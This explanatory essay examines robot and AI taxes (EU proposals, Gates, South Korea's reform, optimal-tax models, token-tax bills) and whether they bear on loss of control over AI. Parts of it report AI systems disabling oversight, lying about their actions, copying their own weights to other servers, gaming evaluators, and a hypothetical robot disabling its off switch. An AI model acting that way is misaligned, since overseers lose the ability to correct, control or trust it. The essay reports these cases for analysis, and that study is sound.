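# Robot taxes and the risk of conflict between humans and advanced AI

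## Two kinds of conflict with machines, and what a tax can do

A robot tax is a tax on machines or software that do work people used to do, or the removal of a tax advantage for them. Economists and lawyers first discussed it for industrial robots, because governments rely largely on taxing the wages of the workers whom robots might replace. The discussion has since shifted to artificial intelligence (AI), and legislators have joined it. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to pay a tax in their own stock.

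The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes a different worry, that people might one day be unable to stop the machines they had built. It traces this worry back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Both worries can be called conflict with machines, but they are separate problems, and a policy that solves one can leave the other unchanged.

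### Losing work and losing control

Economic competition means AI systems taking work, income or resources from people within the law and the market. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online labour platform which found that, four months after ChatGPT's release, freelance writing jobs had declined by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. This happened because customers found a cheaper supplier, not because anyone broke the law or any software malfunctioned.

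It is unclear how far this will go. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the American research institute RAND, estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. The evidence up to the end of 2025 was mixed. National studies of Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, while other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

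Strategic conflict means AI systems and people acting against each other to gain or keep control, possibly with violence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). An engineer sends out a robot with the sole instruction to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it can improve its chances by disabling its off switch and getting rid of anyone who might interfere. It can do this without malice or any desire to survive beyond what the errand requires.

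In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein names three features that would make an AI system an opponent: its goals conflict with people's, it can predict what others will do and plan around that, and it has about as much power as humans. Much weaker systems, such as a coffee robot, pose little danger, and against vastly stronger ones, strategy would hardly matter. Goldstein uses a model of how states bargain before wars to examine whether conflict with systems between these extremes would turn violent.

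Suppose a government taxes every firm that replaces staff with software and pays the money to the people who lost their jobs. Even if the scheme works perfectly, a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and lays nobody off owes nothing and trains the model as before. Or suppose engineers solve the coffee robot's problem, so that every AI system does what its owner wants and stops on command. The freelance writer still loses customers, perhaps sooner, because reliable software is easier to sell.

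The two problems are connected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms under competitive pressure may spend less on safeguards, for instance by granting an AI system wider permissions than they otherwise would. It also distinguishes a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control, even though no system resists them. However, helping displaced workers will not ease these pressures, which require measures aimed at them directly.

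### Why an AI system might resist correction

Developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users do not want.

This can happen because the target in training was only a stand-in for the real aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. It can also happen because a system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

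An agent that runs to the wrong spot in a game is a nuisance, but the danger comes with loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The coffee robot's logic applies generally because, as Goldstein explains, almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, resources and autonomy. Russell dismisses the reply that people could just switch such machines off, since a superhumanly intelligent machine would have anticipated that.

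Laboratory tests have produced small versions of this behaviour. In one study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In the same study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to new servers. Because the researchers staged both situations, the results show that models can act this way but are little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use. Some experts call loss of control implausible, while others think human extinction is a real possibility.

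The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must occur together before control is lost: a system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against people, and its setting gives it the access to do so. People influence all three well before any conflict starts, when they choose what to train, what to release, and what to connect to the power grid or the banking system. If a tax can affect strategic conflict at all, it must do so by changing those choices.

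### The three jobs of a tax

Taxes raise revenue, redistribute income and regulate conduct. In *Corporate Tax* (2025), the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah matches the value added tax to revenue, the individual income tax to redistribution and the corporate tax to regulation.

AI directly strains the first job. By RAND's count, taxes on labour bring in about two-thirds of American federal revenue, and income tax from the top tenth of earners makes up roughly a third of the total. These earners are the lawyers, analysts and software developers whose work RAND expects AI to affect early, and it compares the fiscal shock of displacing even 10 per cent of high earners to that of a recession. Spending on unemployment benefits would rise at the same time. Redistribution would then mean moving some of the gains from AI to the people who lost their jobs to it, in cash or in services such as health care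 and education.

The third job, regulation, works through incentives, and a tax that does the other two well may not regulate at all. Faivre and Cen offer a rule of thumb that the case for a tax as a correction is stronger the closer its base (what the government measures and taxes) is to the harmful activity, while the case for it as a source of money is stronger the closer its base is to profits. A flat tax on AI companies' profits could fund a pension for every displaced writer, but because it would take the same share from careful and reckless companies, it would give neither a reason to change what they train.

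### A corrective tax in small numbers

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed corrective taxes in 1920. A business weighs its own costs but ignores the costs it imposes on others, which economists call externalities. Pigou's remedy was to charge the polluter an amount equal to the harm done to others, according to *Externalities*, Thomas Helbling's (2017) explainer for the International Monetary Fund.

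Suppose a factory's last unit of output earns it 10 and costs its neighbours 15 in doctors' bills and lost tourist trade. Without a tax, the factory makes the unit and the town as a whole is 5 worse off. With a tax of 15, the factory would lose 5 on the unit, so it does not make it. The factory gives up 10 and its neighbours save 15, so the town is 5 better off than without the tax.

The factory stays open under the tax. Suppose an earlier unit earns 40 and does the same 15 of harm. The factory still makes that unit, pays 15 in tax and keeps 25. The table shows both units under four tax rates. The last column is the factory's total earnings minus the total harm to its neighbours. The tax cancels out because the government receives what the factory pays.

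| Tax per unit | Unit that earns 10 | Unit that earns 40 | Net gain to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | made | made | 20 |
| 8 | made | made | 20 |
| 15 | not made | made | 25 |
| 50 | not made | not made | 0 |

With only these two units, any tax between 10 and 40 would work as well as 15. But a real factory makes many units, and some may be worth 12 to the factory and others 18. Only a tax equal to the harm stops every unit that does more harm than good without stopping any others.

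The government collects nothing on the unit that the tax prevents, so a tax that corrects the harm well may raise little revenue. The neighbours still breathe the smoke from the unit that the factory goes on making, and they receive none of the 15 in tax unless the government passes it on. Which remedies are worthwhile depends on what is taxed. Suppose a filter removes the smoke at a cost of 6 per unit. If the tax is on smoke, the factory will fit the filter and make even the last unit at a profit of 4, but if the tax is on output, it has no reason to fit the filter because its tax would stay the same.

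Even without a tax, the neighbours could offer the factory 12 not to make the last unit, and both sides would be better off. Ronald Coase made this argument in 1960, but, as Helbling notes, such bargains need clear property rights, easy negotiation and good information on both sides. The "neighbours" of a company that trains a dangerous AI system are everybody alive, and they have no practical way to negotiate with it.

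### What the result depends on

This outcome depends on four conditions: someone can estimate the harm, someone can measure the activity, the government can collect the tax from the payer, and the payer changes behavior in response to the cost. A tax on smoke meets these conditions fairly well, but a tax on AI meets some better than others.

Harm is hard to estimate even for a data centre, since taking a gallon of water from a dry region does more damage than taking one from a wet region, and it is far harder to estimate for loss of control. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies leave out of their decisions, but they call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative", and setting a tax to match that harm is a separate problem. Measurement is easier where meters exist, as they do for electricity, though the meters do not separate AI from other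 computing. Before collecting the tax, a government must decide whether to charge the company that trained a model, the one that adapted it, or the one that put it to work.

If a corrective tax matches the harm, it hasn't failed when a firm pays it and carries on. The unit that earns 40, for example, is worth making. The common objection that firms will just treat the tax as a fee is valid where the rate is too low, as in the row with a tax of 8, or where no payment could make good the damage. It is also valid where a company expects a lasting advantage from being first, because a tax that is small relative to that advantage will hardly slow the company down.

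Job loss only partly fits the scheme. Faivre and Cen do not regard the replacement of labour as an externality in itself, because the customer saves much of what a worker, such as the freelance writer, loses. They do count wider effects, such as skills losing their value across many occupations at once and public budgets losing payroll tax just as more people need support. The case for a robot tax is therefore strong as a way to raise and share money, but narrower as a way to correct externalities.

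### Who bears the tax, and what moves away

Tax incidence describes who ultimately bears a tax, regardless of who sends in the payment. If the factory owes 15 on a unit and can raise its price by 9, the factory bears 6 and its customers bear 9. A corrective tax can still work in this case, because customers buy less of the harmful product when its price rises. But a redistributive tax can fail if, for example, AI companies pass a levy on to small businesses and poorer users it was supposed to help.

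Leakage occurs when an activity, or the profit from it, moves to a place where the tax does not apply. Companies can build data centres in another state or country, and they can move profits even more easily. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens (the small units of text by which companies bill much AI use), describes how multinationals transfer software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries.

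Leakage does different damage in the two kinds of conflict. When the smoky factory moves to the next valley, the old valley loses jobs and revenue but gets clean air. When a training run, the costly computing process that makes an AI model, moves abroad, the home country also loses revenue but is still exposed to the danger, because a system that escapes control in one country can act in any other through the internet.

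### Four questions for any instrument

Taxes, insurance rules, inspection laws and treaties work very differently, but we can use four questions to compare them as answers to strategic conflict.

- Which decision does the instrument change? The tax on smoke changes what the factory makes. For AI, the decisions that count are whether to train a system, whether to release it, and how much access to give it.
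- Can a government make whoever creates the risk pay? A factory can usually cover the cost of its smoke. A company that causes a catastrophe may owe more than it owns, and an AI system without property has nothing to tax at all.
- Does it act before the harm? The factory knows the tax rate in advance and can cut back next month if it misjudged. Nobody can count on a next month after losing control of a powerful system. Acting early has its own price, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that governments which move on thin evidence may entrench rules that do not work.
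- Does it hold across borders? Helbling uses the climate to show the difficulty: the whole world bears the cost of emissions, and there are few means of compelling those who benefit from them to pay. Tax cooperation itself is fragile. On 20 January 2025, as Avi-Yonah recounts, President Trump signed an order declaring that the international agreement on a minimum level of corporate tax had "no force or effect in the United States", the home of many of the companies that an AI tax would have to reach.

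## The robot tax: proposals, South Korea's law and calculated rates

The European Parliament cannot propose most laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission to propose them. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, drafted such a request on robots for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. Her draft covered both job losses and the risk of humans losing control of robots. The vote on it in February 2017 became one of the first big political fights over a robot tax.

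### What Delvaux proposed and what the Parliament kept

In the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), Delvaux warned that robots might take over much of the work people do and endanger social security "if the current basis of taxation is maintained". She asked governments to consider making companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, as a basis for taxes and social security contributions, but she did not propose a tax herself. Under an annex, companies would have to disclose the number of smart robots they used, the social security contributions they saved by using robots in place of staff, and the share of revenue from robotics and AI. She also urged member states to consider a general basic income. The Japan Times (2016) reported that robot owners could become liable for social security payments, but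 the draft would only have given governments the figures they needed for such a charge.

Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades, and that this could challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species". The practical measures she proposed were much more modest: a register of advanced robots, a model licence under which designers should build in kill switches, and liability and insurance rules for the damage robots cause.

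In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the committee went further than Delvaux on tax. It asked the EU to examine a levy on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using one, to pay for supporting and retraining people who lose their jobs. The committee also replaced the passage about the survival of the species with a statement that it was essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times".

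The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), has no levy, no basic income and no duty on companies to disclose their use of robots, but it keeps the sentence on human control and the kill switches.

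| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee, January 2017 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Consider company reporting for tax purposes | Examine a levy or user fee | Nothing |
| Basic income | Consider it seriously | Debate it | Nothing |
| AI beyond human intellect | Possible within decades, with a threat to human control and survival | Possible in the long term | Possible in the long term |
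| Human control "at all times" | No such sentence | Essential | Essential |

Delvaux blamed the liberal, centre-right and conservative groups. EU Reporter (2017) quotes her disappointment that they "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market".

The Parliament's resolution was a request to the Commission and bound no company, so it did not itself require that people be able to control robots. The model licence advised designers to install kill switches "consistent with reasonable design objectives", which left the decision with the designer. The definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so it arguably excluded AI models that exist only as software. The committee's levy was unrelated to control, since a company would have owed it for using a robot in place of a worker, whether or not anyone could switch the robot off.

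### Gates's argument, in 2017 and again in 2026

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the idea famous in the same month. In an interview transcribed by the World Economic Forum (2017), he gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays income and social security taxes on it. If a robot does the same job, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He wanted the tax to slow automation temporarily and fund other kinds of employment, according to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*. The Washington Times (2017) reports that he preferred a tax to a ban and wanted the labour freed by robots to go into services such as helping old people.

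The phrase "a similar level" is hard to apply because a worker's tax depends on a wage, and a robot has no wage. A tax office could use the wage of the last person who did the job, but after ten years of automation nobody would know what that person would be earning now, and a new factory might never have employed anyone in the job.

Gates returned to the proposal in an essay on 26 August 2026. Its title begins "The turbulent AI era is here", according to TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* (2026). He now wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots, and American legislators have also taken up the idea of taxing tokens. His main argument is that "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines", because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot right away (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots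 to deter businesses from replacing humans*).

A firm that writes off a robot deducts its whole price from taxable profit in the year of purchase. Firms also deduct wages immediately, so the write-off alone gives robots the same tax treatment as workers. The payroll tax favours the robot, because the employer owes no comparable tax on it. In the United States, employer and worker together pay 15.3 per cent of a $50,000 wage in payroll taxes, or $7,650 a year.

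Gates would exempt "purely beneficial uses" such as cheaper medicine and education, though someone would have to decide which uses qualify. He told Axios that the proposed change to the tax system would be bigger than any other in his lifetime (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026).

Like Delvaux's draft, the 2026 essay raises both worries. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that Gates also warns of cyberattacks, biological risks and systems that humans struggle to control. But his two reasons for the tax both concern work: employers would replace people somewhat more slowly, and governments could spend the proceeds on retraining and social support.

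### South Korea's smaller tax credit

While the European Parliament was dropping its levy, South Korea was preparing to reduce a tax break for companies that invested in automation equipment. The government had let these companies subtract part of the cost from their corporate tax, and from 2018 it let them subtract less. Newspapers called the change the world's first robot tax, although strictly speaking it was a cut to a subsidy.

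Accounts of the size of the cut differ. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that opposes robot taxes, puts it at a fall from 7 to 3 per cent of the investment for large firms. Tech Wire Asia's *South Korea first in world to adopt ‘robot tax’*, written when the government announced the plan, gives the existing tax break as between three and seven per cent, and other accounts give a cut of two percentage points. On ITIF's figures, the reform raised the cost of a 100-million-won robot to a large firm, after the credit, from 93 million to 97 million won. On the smaller figure, the increase is 2 million. Either way, the reform made a robot a few per cent more expensive, a mild measure compared with Gates's idea of taxing a robot like a person.

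Even so, firms responded to the reform. In *Investment Effects of a Quasi-Robot Tax* (2025), Holtmann, Braun and colleagues treated it as a natural experiment, since it changed the cost of robots for some firms and not for others. They combined industry data on robot installations with individual firms' accounts. After the reform, investment in automation fell sharply in industries where the cut affected a large share of firms. The affected firms also hired more workers on balance, as would be expected if robots had been replacing workers. Firms with enough money shifted spending away from robots, while those short of finance reduced their total investment.

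This is the best evidence that a robot tax can protect jobs, and Faivre and Cen conclude from it that such a tax might be a cost-effective way to create employment. However, more jobs at the affected firms do not necessarily mean more jobs in South Korea, because these firms may have hired people who would otherwise have worked for their competitors. The firms that reduced their total investment may also be less productive later as a result. ITIF cites the same study but counts the fall in robot installations as the damage.

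A study in a Bank of Korea journal compared 8,771 companies with at least 50 regular employees and found that employment growth was about 2 per cent lower at those that had introduced robots, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. If adopting robots reduces a firm's employment by about 2 per cent, a tax that persuades some firms to wait can save only a fraction of those jobs.

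### How a tax on robots can help

The Korean study can show whether a robot tax saves jobs, but not whether those jobs are worth the output the country gives up. Economists study this trade-off with optimal-tax models. They specify how firms and workers react to taxes, then calculate which rates do the most for people's welfare.

Most economists start from the view that governments should not tax machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees argued in 1971 that a government with good enough taxes on people should let firms produce as efficiently as they can, and redistribute the proceeds afterwards. A robot tax breaks this rule because it makes firms use fewer robots and more workers than would be cheapest. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles worked out when breaking the rule is worthwhile.

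The model economy has two kinds of workers. Routine workers do tasks that robots can also do, so cheaper robots push their wages down. Non-routine workers do the remaining tasks, and they become more productive when robots take over the routine ones. People choose their occupation when they are young, so those who became routine workers before robots got cheap can no longer switch.

If the government could tell these workers apart, it could bill the non-routine workers, pay the routine workers and leave robots untaxed. But an income tax depends on what people earn, and people can choose to earn less. Suppose an engineer earns 60 an hour and a machine operator earns 20, or 800 in a 40-hour week. If the government pays a benefit to anyone who earns 800 or less a week, the engineer can work a little over 13 hours and collect it too. If the benefit is generous enough, some engineers will do this,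 and the government will lose the tax revenue meant to fund it. This limits how much the government can redistribute through income tax.

If the government taxes robots, firms buy fewer of them and compete harder for operators, whose wage rises to 22. Engineers have fewer robots to work with, so their wage falls to 58. An operator now makes 880 in a full week before any benefit. To pass for an operator, an engineer would have to work about 15 hours instead of 13, so fewer engineers will do it, and the government can afford a larger benefit. The robot tax narrows the gap in wages itself, which an income tax could not do without driving engineers to work less.

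A robot tax reduces output, but the loss is very small when the tax is small. Suppose robots cost 100 each. A tax of 2 stops only the purchases of robots that were worth between 100 and 102 to the buyer, so each cancelled purchase costs the economy about 1. A tax of 4 stops about twice as many purchases and costs the economy about 2 on each, so the total loss is four times as large, while the gain to routine workers only roughly doubles. The tax is therefore worth having only if it is small.

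Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that the optimal robot tax is positive while older routine workers are still in the labour force and zero once they have retired. The tax helps these older workers, but young people know what robots can do when they choose an occupation, and a tax that keeps routine wages higher would draw some of them into work with no future.

### The calculated rates, and the gap between labour and capital

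In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derive a formula for the best tax rate on robots. It needs only a few measurable quantities, above all how much robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, rather than a complete model of the economy. With American estimates, the formula gives a tax of between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. They also show that the best rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality keeps rising.

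On a $100,000 robot, the tax would be a single payment of between $1,000 and $3,700. Payroll taxes on the factory worker in Gates's example come to $7,650 every year. The calculations therefore support a robot tax, but one well below what Gates had in mind in 2017. South Korea's cut, at two to four per cent of the robot's price, was close to the calculated range.

Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, but takes into account that many routine workers are in the middle of the income distribution, above cleaners and carers and below managers. A tax that raises routine wages therefore narrows the gap between the middle and the top but widens the gap between the middle and the bottom. In theory, the best policy might be either to tax robots or to subsidise them. For the United States, Thuemmel finds that a tax is better, but that it increases welfare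 only slightly. As robots get cheaper, both the best tax and the gain from it become negligible.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of more than 25 per cent. They estimate that the rate for equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s and fell to about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform.

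Suppose, for example, that a worker would do a job for 95 and a machine would do it for 100. Without taxes, the worker is cheaper. With a tax of 25 per cent on the wage and 5 per cent on the machine's cost, the worker costs the firm 118.75 and the machine 105. The taxes therefore nudge the firm towards buying the machine, as Gates describes, even though the machine uses more of the economy's resources than the worker would.

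In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, the best policy is to tax labour less and capital more, which would raise employment by about 4 per cent. A tax on automation is only a second choice, for when a government cannot change the general rates. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, by contrast, justify a robot tax as a way to redistribute income. Someone who cares little about inequality could reject their argument and still want to close the gap between tax rates on labour and capital.

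### The objections, and how good they are

A robot is hard to define. An industrial arm on an assembly line is clearly one, but accounting software replaces clerks without having any moving parts, and a modern tractor does the work of many labourers. If the law taxes arms and not software, firms will buy software. South Korea largely avoided this problem because it already had a tax credit for automation equipment, and firms that wanted the credit had to show that their purchases qualified. Under a new tax, every firm will instead argue that its machine is not a robot. Lower payroll taxes would also narrow the gap between taxes on workers and taxes on machines, without requiring a definition of a robot, but the government would lose revenue just when it needs money for displaced workers.

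Economists most often object that a robot tax would reduce productivity. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, said in 2017 that Gates's tax risked being "protectionism against progress", as Pringle recalls. The economist Robert Seamans warned that year that it would discourage investment and might reduce hiring where robots and workers complement each other. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, a study of Korean manufacturers, describes how automation can increase hiring. Automation lowers the cost of production, so sales rise and the firm needs more people for the remaining tasks.

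Gates replies that critics overlook the value of work to people and to society, and that a richer world can "afford a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. In the optimal-tax models, a small tax still has a net benefit after subtracting the lost output, so Summers's objection is much stronger against a high tax than against a low one.

An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) takes the objection further. It argues that savings from higher productivity return to the economy as wages, profits and lower prices, which create new jobs, so there is "zero relationship" between productivity growth and overall unemployment. Even if this is true, it doesn't address the harm in the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, where routine workers suffer because their wages fall and would suffer just as much with no unemployment.

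A robot tax could also push production abroad. A separate commentary by ITIF (2026) argues that slower adoption does not preserve jobs in the long run, because companies will invest where they can raise productivity faster. South Korea has a lot of this investment to lose, as it had about 1,012 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023. A charge of 2 or 3 per cent on robots is probably too small to move many factories by itself, but the risk would be greater with a tax at Gates's original level.

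Others doubt that there is a problem to solve yet. Anil Gupta, a business professor, answered Gates in August 2026 that hiring and entry-level data show no disruption (University of Maryland's Smith School, *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings*, 2026). He would turn to a four-day week if displacement grew. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also rejected the tax within days (Fortune, 2026), though his company sells the hardware that AI runs on. In the optimal-tax models, the tax does the most good early, while the workers who cannot switch are still at work, so a government that waits for clear evidence of displacement may miss the years when the tax would be most useful.

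### A robot that always obeys

In all of these models, a robot is something a firm buys, like a lathe. It has a price, does a known amount of work, and its owner keeps the proceeds. It never refuses an instruction or pursues an aim of its own. The only people it can hurt are the workers whose wages fall when firms buy more robots, and the calculated rates depend on how far those wages fall.

These rates can be a misleading guide to danger. An AI system that designed viruses in a laboratory where no human had done this work before would lower nobody's wage, so there would be no redistributive case for taxing it, however dangerous it was. In Thuemmel's framework, if a machine raised the wages of the poorest workers, the best policy might be to subsidise it, even if its makers did not know how to switch it off.

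In the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, the optimal robot tax falls to zero as the older routine workers retire. Over the same decades, AI systems may become far more capable and so harder to control. If they do, a government that followed the model would be phasing out its tax as the risk of strategic conflict grew.

Newer arguments for taxing automation also focus on lost income. Faivre and Cen cite work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who point out that workers who lose their jobs spend less. Each firm that replaces staff with AI reduces the sales of other firms and ignores this loss, so Falk and Tsoukalas want a corrective tax on automation. Their argument answers the doubt about whether displacement is an externality, but the harm it describes still comes from lost wages, which hurt other firms as well as workers.

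The economists set out to study inequality, so their models reasonably leave out the possibility that robots disobey. It would be a mistake to use their rates for a different purpose. A robot tax could slow the development of dangerous systems only indirectly, by leading firms to use a little less AI and so leaving developers with a little less money for training. At rates of 1 to 4 per cent, this effect would hardly be noticeable.

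### Would less grievance mean less conflict?

A better indirect argument for the tax is that it would reduce hostility all round by paying to support people who lose their living to machines. These people become angry and may riot, sabotage machines or vote for reckless leaders. The committee version of Delvaux's report justified its levy partly by "the preservation of social cohesion". The investor Vinod Khosla, in *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, warns that without tax reform, a democracy with mass underemployment will decide capitalism itself is the problem.

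History supports the first part of this argument, that labour-saving machines can cause unrest. *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, studies the English "Captain Swing" riots of the early 1830s, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines. Parishes with more threshing machines had more riots. To test whether the machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil, which made the machines more useful to some farmers than to others, and the result held. There was less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poor.

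The money could come from taxes on something other than robots. Jacopo Ponticelli and Voth looked at European countries from 1919 to 2008 in *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020) and found that cuts in public spending led to more riots, demonstrations and strikes, while tax increases had much less effect. If that holds for AI, it is the spending on displaced workers that prevents unrest, and a government could support them equally well with revenue from a robot tax, a value added tax or a tax on profits.

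The argument fails when it moves from unrest to strategic conflict. Unrest is a conflict between people who lose from a technology and people who own or permit it. A misaligned AI system would resist correction because being switched off would keep it from its goal. Giving displaced workers a decent income would not weaken that reason, nor would it change the system's goals, foresight or power, which make it an opponent in Goldstein's account.

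There might still be a weaker link through politics. A government facing riots has less attention for supervising AI laboratories, and frightened leaders may take risks they otherwise would not. Good support for workers could plausibly help, but the evidence on riots does not measure this effect.

A robot tax could also weaken restraints on AI, because public anger sometimes slows a technology down. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. If the main pressure on governments to restrain AI comes from people who fear for their jobs, a generous programme funded by a robot tax might remove that pressure while the laboratories carried on as before. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, which is a good reason to support displaced workers for their own sake and not to count that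 support as protection against AI systems that people cannot control.

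## Taxes on tokens, API calls and training runs

A tax office would struggle to define a robot, but it could easily learn how much AI a company sells, because AI companies count tokens to bill their customers. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made this point in The American Prospect when he called for a tax on AI that would slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. Most supporters of token taxes share these aims. Since 2023, a few people have proposed taxing the use or training of AI models for a different reason, to slow the development of dangerous models.

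### The revenue at risk

In 1950, American businesses and individuals each paid about half of federal taxes. By 2024, according to RAND, individuals' income and payroll taxes made up 84 per cent. This share is larger than the two-thirds that comes from labour, because individuals also pay income tax on dividends, interest and capital gains.

RAND simulated a 10 per cent shock to employment from AI. The effect on public finances depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether a few AI companies can charge monopoly prices. If the workers find jobs and AI is expensive, tax revenue rises, since labour taxes hold up and business taxes increase by 0.8 percentage points of GDP. If they find no jobs, labour taxes fall by 1.5 points and business taxes rise by only 0.2. If AI is cheap, competing firms pass their savings on to customers, so prices and corporate tax receipts fall while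 the national debt stays the same.

Other forecasts vary. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a worst case from the Windfall Trust in which developed countries lose 15 per cent of their tax revenue. It also cites a 2024 Congressional Budget Office report that left open the possibility that new jobs would make up for the lost ones.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood worked out how much a government could ever raise from labour as AI takes over more of the economy. *Position*, the paper in favour of token taxes, gives their formula:

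maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, so 1 − α is the workers' share. The elasticity ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the government taxes it more heavily. If ε were zero, the government could in theory take the workers' entire share. Because people do work less when taxed more, revenue falls above a certain tax rate. The table shows that rate and the revenue it raises, with ε set at 0.5 for illustration.

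| Workers' share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

Governments tax wages far below this maximum, so they could raise rates for a while as the tax base shrinks. But as the workers' share approaches zero, so does the maximum, and no tax rate on wages can prevent that. The formula gives the maximum as a share of GDP, so the amount of revenue also depends on the size of GDP. If AI cut the workers' share from 60 to 30 per cent but doubled GDP, the maximum revenue would rise from 46 to 52 per cent of the old GDP. The government might still be short of money if many more people needed its support.

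Korinek and Lockwood's main remedy is to tax consumption, at least until AI systems consume much of what the economy produces. *Position* treats a token tax as one such tax.

### From Amodei's suggestion to a bill in Congress

In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested a token tax whose revenue the government would redistribute to offset job losses (Manton, 2025, *UBI*). He said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that displacement on this scale has not happened so far.

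By 2026 Amodei had become less specific about the tax. He wrote that a universal basic income might become necessary, and that governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 set out different responses for unemployment of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an "unprecedented" level. The American rate was then 4.3 per cent. The proposals include basic income and shared ownership only at the highest level. For safety and security, Anthropic proposed giving the government power to "block or deter" roll-outs rather than relying on these economic measures.

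Casar and two other Democrats introduced a token tax bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), on 6 August. The House referred it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Large companies that develop foundation models (general-purpose AI models) or sell access to them would pay the higher of two amounts. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2 per cent of the value of a company's tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates.

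Both rates rise with U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA. The starting rates apply while U-4 is 5 per cent or lower. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law and would exempt some research and non-profit uses.

All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, modelled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, schools and charities to create jobs in fields such as housing and child care. According to PRIA, the jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health cover and 12 weeks of paid leave, and a person would have to do the main duties.

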